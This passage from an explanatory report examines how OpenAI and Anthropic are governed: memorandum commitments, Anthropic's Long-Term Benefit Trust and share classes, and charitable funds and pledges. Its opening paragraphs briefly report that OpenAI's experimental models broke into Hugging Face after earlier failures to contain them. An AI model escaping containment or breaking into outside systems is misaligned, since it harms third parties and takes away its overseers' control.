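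In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It said the committee would oversee the investigation. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier failures to contain the models or had any part in the decisions that led to the break-in.

The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although OpenAI Group must supply staff for free if the Foundation reasonably needs them. The committee's members serve part-time. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". That description reasonably reflects who does the research, but it omits the supervision that the attorneys general negotiated.

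In the same September review, the coalition checked all 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI was meeting five and presumed, with little public evidence, that it was meeting eight more. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule for safety, support for the Foundation and the independence of directors. It thought OpenAI was partly meeting its commitment to protect teenagers, and could not tell whether the required board committees existed. The other two, on the second Foundation-only director and the first annual report, were not yet due, though OpenAI has since appointed the director. The coalition is a critic of OpenAI, but it could only presume compliance on eight commitments, which shows how little outsiders can check.

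Neither attorney general is known to have gone to court over the terms. California sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on unfair competition and nuisance law, not breach of the memorandum. Those laws allow civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide for.

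### The planned stock exchange listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential preliminary papers for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Stan's *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (2026) reported that in September Altman ruled out listing that year because of OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, calling it an "ill-advised moment". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December 1 OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after weak demand led it to lower both the amount and the valuation.

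A listing would not end the memorandum or take away the Foundation's Class N shares. OpenAI Group would also need the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of shares that can vote on electing directors. But selling more shares would shrink the Foundation's stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. With the Foundation at 22.3%, removal would need the support of about 86% of the other shares, compared with about 78% if its stake fell to 15%.

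New shareholders might also press the directors to give the mission less weight wherever the safety rule does not apply. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that the Foundation's power over directors and the safety committee's contractual rights will continue after a stock market listing.

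## Can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust make the company serve humanity?

No charity controls Anthropic, but the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outsiders with no financial stake in the company, help choose its board. They can elect and remove three of its seven directors on their own and have a say over a fourth. They have no authority to set prices or stop a product release. The farmer can't sue them, because the trust's designers gave that right to the company and some of its shareholders.

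### Why Anthropic created the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was not enough. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a PBC's directors, so the directors have strong reasons to put stockholders first, even though the law lets them do otherwise.

Anthropic explained the problem in terms of externalities, which are a transaction's costs or benefits to people who took no part in it, such as smoke from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. If AI lowers the price of the farmer's maize, she can't charge the developer for her loss. Anthropic thought that AI might have larger externalities, both good and bad, than any earlier technology, and that laws had not caught up.

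Anthropic decided to create "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no interest in profits. The idea dates from 2021, when the company's early investment documents provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee. The committee was not going to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to look for flaws in the design and search for suitable people.

Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions. They might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, which looks like it would include what to charge in poor countries. The trust therefore fits the narrowest reading of "benefit humanity", that AI should do no catastrophic harm,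 much better than the readings about access or money.

### The trustees

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post for a Harvard Law School forum. They wrote that the trust has five voting trustees, along with a Delaware trust institution whose few administrative powers keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

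The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects and its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trustee who pursued the public's interests and ignored the stockholders' would therefore depart from the trust's purpose.

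Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the others must decide each year whether to keep them.

By October 2026 the only one of the original five trustees left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.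 The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, would be a trustee, but Lichtenberg did not list him in October.

Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that picking five people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Those doubts have weakened a little, since other trustees chose most of the current ones. Given his career, Shah, the chair, may also care more than most about people in poor countries. But the farmer would be relying on what Shah personally cares about, and Shah's term lasts a year.

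### What the trustees can do with their share

The trustees' main power is electing directors, which they do through a special class of stock called Class T. In 2023 it let them elect one of five board members, rising to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The stock had a very small financial value at first but now has none, and Ortutay reported that the trustees cannot sell it.

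Under an agreement with the company, they also have a right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, for example, or when the expense would clearly outweigh the benefit.

Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the company's charter from shortly before the listing, gave as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The post presumed that the warning gives trustees time to act through their directors. In this account, the trustees have no veto of their own. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust can stop company decisions,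 but it can do so only if enough directors agree with the trustees.

### Who can enforce the trust, and who can change it

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue a careless or dishonest trustee, so someone else must be able to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement lets the company enforce it, as well as groups of stockholders who have held enough of the stock for long enough.

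Some readers worried that this clause might give investors a way to control the trustees. AI Lab Watch listed it among its concerns in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known critique of the arrangement, but said it did not know what the clause meant. The same critic later reported, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that an independent person had called it a normal feature of Delaware law that matters only if the trustees break the rules. That reading is more natural, because a right to enforce an agreement is a right to hold trustees to its terms, not to tell them whom to elect.

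The rules on amendment matter more. As the designers described them in 2023, there were three ways to make a material change to the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on it.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on it, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could impose it without the trustees' consent.

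The designers called the power of a supermajority of stockholders to act without the trustees a "failsafe". The required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful, but the designers did not publish the percentages. AI Lab Watch objected that nobody could judge the failsafe without those numbers, and that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to use it.

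In 2024 AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. Changing the trust's rights in that document required a set level of stockholder approval and the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the trustees had elected three, any two of those three could block a change. This was better protection than AI Lab Watch had feared, but it covered only the certificate. Anthropic had not released the separate trust agreement, which might have contained an easier way to weaken the trust.

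As of October 7, 2026, Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement, according to loops, who found nothing in the latest certificate that would let shareholders override the trustees and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement. The certificate allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the trustees' consent. It also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that might restrict whom the trustees could elect.

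The prospectus of October 2026 described a new balance of power, in which the people best placed to override the trustees are inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The investors whom AI Lab Watch worried about now seem less of a threat. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%.

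### Shares and votes since the listing

Anthropic has had five classes of stock since its shares began trading in November 2026. Three of them exist only to give someone votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
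| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Election of Class T directors, and no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Class F share matters most on general questions, because it outvotes everyone else combined and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares. On Lichtenberg's figures, that gives the seven founders about a tenth of the company's financial value, yet they hold a majority of the votes. They would keep that majority even if each gave away 98% of their shares.

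The seven are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah and Sam McCandlish. They decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out, any four of them can control it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share expires if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven are members of the founders' company.

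*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) described the employees' Class E stock as giving them a vote on specified protections. That would fit Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders need the employees' support for the override. If so, the employees are a check on the founders, because they could refuse to help them remove an obstacle. But many employees also own Anthropic stock, so they would lose money from a plan that cost shareholders money.

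### Who chooses the seven directors

News reports have often said that the trust picks four of the seven directors, but there is an important exception for one of the four. Anthropic used similar wording in its prospectus, where it said the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board.

The trustees alone elect and remove three directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders decide those elections because they hold 50.1% of the votes. The trustees also nominate the seventh director, who could break a tie between the two groups. But Ortutay reported that appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders would probably control.

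Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally expects such a committee to be independent of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on the filing, explained that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trustees' control of the board thus legally allows a founder to help block their choice of the director who would complete that control.

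The committee's veto over removal could matter as much as its veto over appointment. Suppose the trustees nominate someone they trust, the committee agrees, and two years later the new director votes with management on every close question. The trustees cannot replace the director unless the committee agrees. The same rule could also help the trustees, since it would protect a seventh director who annoys the founders from sudden dismissal by trustees under pressure.

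An empty board seat can also shift power. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats before the listing, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors from the trust and three from the other shareholders. For more than four months, the certificate then in force allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie between the two groups unless he had a conflict of interest.

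The balance will change again if most of the founders leave and the Class F share expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick hostile takeover harder. If the trust lost its Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, according to the Reuters article.

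### If the trustees wanted cheap access for poor countries

Suppose the trustees conclude that Anthropic should offer Claude for $1 a month in 50 poor countries. The company's finance staff expect this to cost $500 million a year, and management refuses. The farmer could afford $1 a month, so the outcome matters to her.

The trustees would probably begin by asking for information, such as the cost estimate, the number of users in each country and any research on what those users need. Management could remove confidential details about customers, but it would have trouble withholding the rest, since the request directly concerns how Anthropic balances profit against the public's interests.

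They could then try to persuade the chief executive and the board. Popular AI reported that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they could not go further on their own. Persuasion might still work, because $500 million is about 0.03% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters gave before the listing, and executives might rather pay it than quarrel in public with Ben Bernanke.

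If management still refused, the three directors the trustees elect could propose the plan to the full board, where it would need four of the seven votes. The balancing duty of a PBC's directors would allow them to either approve or reject it. Directors have to use their own judgment, so the trustees couldn't order the three to vote yes.

If two of the trustees' three directors vote for the plan and the third votes against it, the trustees can replace the third with someone who already supports it. This is the strongest action they can take without anyone's permission, and it gives the plan three votes. If the founders' three directors all oppose the plan, the result depends on the seventh director.

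The founders can block the trustees at this point. If the seventh director opposes the plan, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to replace that director, and the committee includes a member of the management team that rejected the plan. If the seat is empty, the committee can turn down every nominee who favors cheap access. The vote would then be three to three, and the plan would fail if the chief executive has kept his right to break ties. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority."

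Now suppose the seventh director supports the plan and the board approves it by four votes to three. Management must carry it out, and the board could dismiss a chief executive who refused. But the founders could still overrule the trust if they persuaded enough employees. They might not need to use this power, because the trustees would know about it from the beginning and might decide that a price list was not worth the risk of losing their influence over catastrophic dangers.

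The farmer could do nothing at any stage except write to the trustees. Her best hope would be that the founders already agreed with the trustees. Then the plan would pass easily, and no public investor could vote it down.

### Whether the trust is powerless

The trust's designers argue that it combines independence with accountability. Trustees who gain nothing from Anthropic's profits can consider the public's interests, which ordinary stockholders have little reason to do. But no outsider elected these few people, who together can choose much of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies. Someone must be able to stop them if they become careless or fall under someone else's influence. Morley and colleagues presented the one-year terms, the right to enforce the trust and the supermajority override as safeguards against this. They called the whole arrangement "a kind of modest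 experiment". They were Anthropic's lawyers and had reason to defend it, but the problem of keeping trustees both independent and accountable is real.

AI Lab Watch accepted that someone might need power over the trust, and complained mainly about secrecy. It argued that publishing the percentages would have been easy for Anthropic, so the most likely reason for withholding them was that they would look bad. This inference was reasonable at the time but went somewhat too far. The critic read the certificate soon afterwards, found no hidden weakness, and counted that as a small point in the trust's favor. The secrecy was still a problem, because for three years Anthropic cited the trust as evidence of its good intentions while outsiders could not check how easily investors could end it.

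A better argument from the same critique is that an override can constrain trustees even if stockholders never use it. Trustees may avoid serious disagreements if they believe stockholders would respond by taking away their powers. This is hard to test, because trustees who were afraid to act would look much the same from outside as trustees who were content. No public dispute between the trustees and Anthropic's management has yet shown which is the case.

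The trustees' record gives some support to the critics. On AI Lab Watch's reading of the certificate, they would have the power to elect three of five directors from November 2024. Yet in 2024 they had still not replaced two of their own members, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, months after they left. The trustees' fourth director on the present board, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026, and Kreps's resignation a month later left them with three. A reader who replied to AI Lab Watch's critique distinguished governance that is "ineffective by design" from governance that is "ineffective in practice". Leaving seats empty is a failure in practice, and the trustees can correct it without amending the trust agreement.

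The trustees have no authority over daily decisions by design, and Anthropic never promised otherwise. This matters less for the dangers the trust is mainly meant to address, because directors the trustees elect can ask hard questions before a release. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom the trustees had elected. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the original five trustees and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

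So "powerless" is too strong, because the trustees can place three people of their choice on the board and keep them there against the wishes of every investor. But they can't outvote determined founders. That is clearer under the structure in place since the listing than under the one Anthropic described in 2023, when it said the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. If investors push Anthropic to abandon a costly commitment and the founders resist, the Class F and Class T shares together protect the commitment very well, since their holders elect all seven directors. If the founders lose interest in the commitment, the trustees can object and delay, but may not be able to do more.

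### Power over directors and a duty to the public

Even a trust that controlled the whole board would not owe the farmer anything. The trustees have the power to choose directors and a duty to use it for the trust's purpose. They would break that duty by selling their votes or electing their relatives, but not obviously by electing directors who charge full price everywhere, because the purpose is a responsible balance and a board can responsibly strike many balances.

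If the trustees never discussed poor countries, someone might argue that they had neglected people whom Anthropic's conduct affects. But the parties known to be able to enforce the trust are the company, whose management might have opposed cheap access to Claude, and long-standing stockholders, who would bear its cost. They are more likely to sue trustees for being too generous to the public than for not being generous enough. A court that found a breach could order the trustees to consider the question properly, and perhaps remove them, but it would have no reason to set the price of Claude in poor countries.

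The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a charity, so two attorneys general can act for the public if its directors misuse their control of the company. Anthropic's trust is probably not legally charitable, because its purpose includes stockholders' returns, and Morley and colleagues named no public official among those who can enforce it. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company than OpenAI's directors, most of whom sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company, but the trustees answer to fewer people outside the company.

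Delaware's statute on purpose trusts allowed the drafters to name enforcers in the trust agreement, and they named the company and its stockholders. They could presumably have added a global health charity or an association of smallholder farmers, with the right to ask a court whether the trustees had considered people too poor to be customers. That would not have guaranteed anyone a cheaper subscription, but it would have given this right to an organization outside Anthropic that had a reason to use it.

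## How much has been set aside for the public, and who decides where it goes?

OpenAI and Anthropic have together earmarked shares worth more than $200 billion for the public, but little of this has been paid out so far. OpenAI's part belongs to a charity, which must use it for its mission but can choose when. Anthropic plans to keep its part in a company that it owns. Neither developer set an amount for people in poor countries when it announced these plans.

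### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and has given away

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation had assets of about $167 billion, more than any other American charity. The nonprofit had started the year with about $14 million on hand. The New York Times reported the $167 billion figure on December 1, 2026, from a tax filing it had obtained, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quoted the report.

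Almost none of the new wealth is cash. About $140.2 billion of it was equity in OpenAI Group, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, which seem to be the Foundation's warrant. An accountant can estimate the warrant's value today, but the Foundation will get nothing from it unless OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold by 2040. The equity is easier to sell, but OpenAI Group is not yet on a stock exchange, so the Foundation would have to find private buyers.

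In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned at the end of the year. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. The $1 billion is only about 0.6% of its assets.

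The Foundation's largest promise is the $25 billion that Taylor announced in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience". The health work is to start with open collections of medical data and funding for scientists. Taylor compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry, which developed to protect banks, hospitals and power grids from the dangers of the internet.

Taylor gave no deadline, so the Foundation could take 50 years to commit the whole sum without breaking its promise. If it kept approving $1 billion every eight months, it would need almost 17 years. The $1 billion it has already approved is a firmer commitment, at least where the Foundation has signed grant agreements, because recipients can usually enforce agreements that set an amount and a schedule.

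### Why the Foundation has no minimum payout

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, as the Gates Foundation does. Private foundations must distribute roughly 5% of the value of their investments each year, and they owe a 30% tax on any shortfall. Public charities have no such minimum.

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity despite its name, so it is exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The Times noted that it "is not private", and it files Form 990 rather than Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations. If the rule applied to its $140.2 billion of equity, the foundation would have to pay out about $7 billion a year and would meet its $25 billion commitment in less than four years.

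The OpenAI Foundation's status as a public charity also helps it keep control of OpenAI. A private foundation and its insiders generally may not own more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them, so if the Foundation were a private foundation, it would probably have had to sell part of its 26% stake. Instead, it can keep the whole stake for as long as its directors like, and it doesn't have to sell shares to meet a payout rule.

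The Internal Revenue Service expects a charity's work to be commensurate with its resources. But this standard sets no minimum percentage, and a charity can argue that it is saving for a larger program. The attorneys general who oversee the Foundation could object if its directors hoarded money without a reason, though they would have trouble showing how much spending was too little.

The charity has a reasonable case for waiting, because selling shares early gives up any later growth in their value. If the shares double over five years, it can give away twice as much by waiting. It also needs time to hire people who can judge grants, and has been hiring them in 2026.

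But shares in a single technology company can also lose most of their value, and a prudent charity would normally spread that risk. Delay also harms the people who need help. If the maize farmer loses her land after two bad harvests, a larger grant in 2035 will not get it back. Most of the directors who have to weigh these considerations also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and in that role they might prefer that the company's largest charitable shareholder did not sell.

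### Where OpenAI's grants have gone

Most of the 2025 grants appear to have stayed in the United States. Taylor mentioned a $50 million People-First AI Fund, which OpenAI had opened to American nonprofits. In December 2025 OpenAI announced the fund's first grants, $40.5 million for 208 organizations. Those figures nearly match the totals in the tax filing, so the fund probably accounts for almost everything the Foundation gave that year.

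The work has since become more international. By October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had three programs, on life sciences and curing diseases, on AI resilience, and on civil society and philanthropy. It described the last as "helping communities worldwide benefit from AI now and at scale". In September it published posts on forecasts for smallholder farmers and on spreading the benefits of AI "starting with voice". Its home page illustrated the second post with a woman speaking into a phone in a field. A voice service could help farmers who cannot read easily or whose language has little written material.

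The home page had no amounts or countries for any of this, and the totals in the press do not separate grants at home from grants abroad, so there is no good public figure for how much has reached people in poor countries. The amount was probably close to zero in 2025, and for 2026 it could be anything from a few million dollars to a large part of what the Foundation has paid out.

The Foundation's next tax return should provide better information. Charities that make substantial grants abroad must report them by region on Schedule F of Form 990. The Foundation filed its 2024 return in November 2025, so if it keeps to that timetable, the public will not see the 2026 figures until late 2027. Even then, the schedule would give an incomplete picture. A grant to an American university to improve African weather forecasts would count as domestic, and a grant to an office in Nairobi would count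 as African even if most of the money was spent on software from California.

### Anthropic's fund inside the company

Anthropic announced its own plan on October 18, 2026, about a month before its shares began trading. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

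Anthropic's initial public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so 5% of the company would be worth about $75 billion, three times OpenAI's $25 billion commitment. Divided equally among the world's eight billion people, $75 billion would come to about $9 each.

It is not clear whether the stockholders have approved the plan. They had not by October 21, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). If a general vote took place after the listing, the founders could have approved the plan alone with their majority of that vote. Approval would allow the company to put shares into the Fund, but would not by itself oblige anyone to give them away.

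The Fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to ordinary nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". It ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

This flexibility has some uses. A charity may give cash to people who are poor or have suffered a disaster, but it would struggle to pay every office worker who lost a job to AI, including those with comfortable savings, whereas an LLC could. Anthropic's example was the effect of AI on workers, and it has already committed $200 million to research and remedies in that area. The farmer has less need of an LLC, because charities can already give cash to people as poor as she is, and several do.

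The LLC form also means that the shares stay in the company when they enter the Fund. Suppose four sisters own a bakery in equal parts, and the bakery puts newly created shares, 5% of the total, into a new subsidiary. Each sister still owns a quarter of the whole business, because the bakery owns the subsidiary. The sisters become poorer only when the subsidiary gives away those shares or the money from selling them. Similarly, Anthropic's other shareholders would bear no cost until the Fund made a gift.

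Delaware law lets the owner of an LLC manage it unless the LLC's agreement provides otherwise, so Anthropic's board would by default decide what the Fund gives, to whom and when. The board could perhaps also take the shares back, if neither the LLC agreement nor the terms of the stockholders' approval forbids it. In October EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money.

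If the board does run the Fund, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have some influence over it. The three directors whom the trustees elect on their own could press for larger or earlier gifts, but they would need a fourth vote.

The OpenAI Foundation is legally more separate from its company, if not in its membership. OpenAI Group cannot take back the Foundation's shares, and the Foundation must use them for a charitable purpose. The Foundation must also file a public return listing its larger grants. An LLC has none of these duties. Anthropic can also choose how much to say about the Fund in its required reports to stockholders.

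The Fund's legal position is weak compared with that of Anthropic's suppliers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, reported that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is close to the value of the Fund's 5%. Nearly all of the company's commitments are for computing power and infrastructure, and a supplier that Anthropic fails to pay can sue under its contract.

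### How large the Fund could become

The Fund's share of Anthropic could grow well beyond 5%, depending on how the company counts the 50% increases. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written audit of the announcement and its press coverage, points out that the wording allows two ways of counting them.

The increases could compound, with each step 50% above the last. If the baseline is 100, the steps come at 150, 225, about 338, 506 and 759, and the next would be at 1,139. A tenfold rise, to 1,000, therefore includes five full steps. The Fund would have 5% plus five times 2%, or 15%, about what Amazon owns now.

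Alternatively, each step could be 50% of the original baseline, so the steps would come at 150, 200, 250 and so on. A tenfold rise is an increase of 900%, or eighteen steps. The Fund would have 5% plus eighteen times 2%, or 41%.

| Anthropic's value, as a multiple of the baseline | Fund's stake if steps compound | Fund's stake if steps count from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
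| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |
| 25 | 19% | 101% |

If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a tenfold rise would make Anthropic worth $15 trillion. If the board added every share it could, the Fund would then hold shares worth $2.25 trillion under the compounding method and $6.15 trillion under the other.

The announcement does not settle which method is right. Its wording slightly favors counting from the baseline, because it measures each increase "above a set baseline" and mentions no other reference point. But that method would entitle the Fund to more than the entire company once Anthropic was worth 25 times the baseline. Nobody would deliberately design such a rule without a ceiling, so Anthropic more likely meant the steps to compound. Public investors would also find a 15% stake much easier to accept than a 41% stake.

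When the board can add more also depends on the baseline, and The Stochastic Parrot found no figure for it in the announcement. If the baseline is the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026, the listing price was already about 55% higher. Anthropic would then have passed the first step before trading began, and the board could add another 2%, worth about $30 billion. If the baseline is the listing price, the board can add nothing until Anthropic is worth $2.25 trillion.

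Under either method, additions are at the board's discretion. If the company's value rose tenfold, the directors could leave the Fund at 5% without breaking any promise. A formula that lets a board give more is useful if the directors are generous, because they can point to a public plan when investors complain, but it does not set a minimum. OpenAI's old profit cap did give the nonprofit a right to money, though only above a limit that could rise.

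### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic said that the Fund, together with pledges by its founders and employees, would dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), an Associated Press story. About half of the employees pledge some of their shares to good causes through a company matching program.

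The Fund is only a quarter of that 20%. The seven founders have about 240 million shares each, worth about $139 billion in total at the offering price of $83. 80% of that would be about $112 billion, or 7% to 8% of the company. That leaves around 7%, or roughly $100 billion, for the employees' pledges and the company's match. So most of what Anthropic describes as dedicated to the public depends on gifts from individuals.

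A promise to give money to charity is often hard to enforce in the United States, because the charity has usually given nothing in return. Courts have sometimes enforced such promises anyway. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), Mary Johnston had promised a college $5,000, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early and later withdrew the promise. New York's highest court enforced the promise against her estate, because the college had taken on a duty to create a scholarship fund in her name when it accepted the $1,000.

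The college could sue because Johnston had made her promise to it, whereas a founder who promises the world in general to give away 80% of a fortune has made no promise to any particular charity. If he changed his mind, or died and left everything to his children, probably nobody could sue as the college did. He could make the pledge binding by signing an agreement with a named charity or by transferring the shares.

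The matching program is probably easier to enforce. An employee who gives up shares in return for Anthropic's promise to add shares of its own could sue if the company failed to do so, though the result would depend on the program's terms. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic did not say in its announcement where the founders' and employees' pledged shares are. Donors cannot take back any shares that a charity already owns.

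Even an irrevocable gift can take years to help anyone. Many wealthy Americans give shares to donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that Musk used for some of his gifts to OpenAI. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately, but federal law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity. If Anthropic's staff use these accounts, their shares could legally stay in them for decades.

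Employees and founders may still be the farmer's best hope among these donors. Hundreds of people choosing charities separately are likely to include some who care most about global poverty, and they can give without a board's permission. But she cannot know who they are, and a founder is free to fund AI safety research or a museum instead.

### Who could compel payment

The amounts in the table overlap. For example, the OpenAI Foundation would pay its $25 billion out of its existing assets. The Anthropic figures use the company's valuation at its listing.

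| Commitment | Amount | Legal form | Who decides | Who could compel payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's assets | About $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion of rights to shares | Public charity | The Foundation's board | The attorneys general, if directors neglect or misuse the assets, but not on any fixed schedule |
| Foundation's health and AI resilience commitment | $25 billion, with no deadline | Public announcement | The Foundation's board | Nobody directly |
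| Foundation's recent grant commitments | About $1 billion | Grants to particular organizations | The Foundation's board | Recipients with signed agreements |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion, if stockholders approve | LLC that Anthropic owns | Anthropic's board, unless the LLC's agreement provides otherwise | No known outsider |
| Additions to the Fund | 2% of shares for each 50% rise in value | Option for the board | Anthropic's board | Nobody |
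| Founders' pledge | 80% of their wealth, including about $112 billion of Anthropic shares | Personal promises | Each founder | Probably nobody, until a founder signs an agreement with a charity |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | Perhaps 7% of shares, about $100 billion | Matching program | Each employee, within the program's rules | Possibly employees who have given shares, and charities with signed pledges |

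## Could a contract oblige a developer to share a windfall?

A developer that publicly promises to give money away owes it to nobody in particular. It could bind itself by signing a contract with an organization that wants the money and can sue for it. In 2020, researchers at Oxford University designed such a contract, the windfall clause, to cover extraordinarily large profits.

### From a principle to a contract

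The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought a company could still make money from superintelligence, perhaps by keeping all its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and distributing anything above that to everyone.

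*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which was partly funded by OpenAI, developed this suggestion into a legal proposal. Developers would have to sign before anyone knew which of them, if any, would make such profits, because a developer that already had the profits would have little reason to agree. Office workers who buy lottery tickets together agree before the draw to split any prize for the same reason. A developer that signs early promises money it will probably never make, and in return it may get goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that a government will seize its profits.

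### How much a signatory would owe

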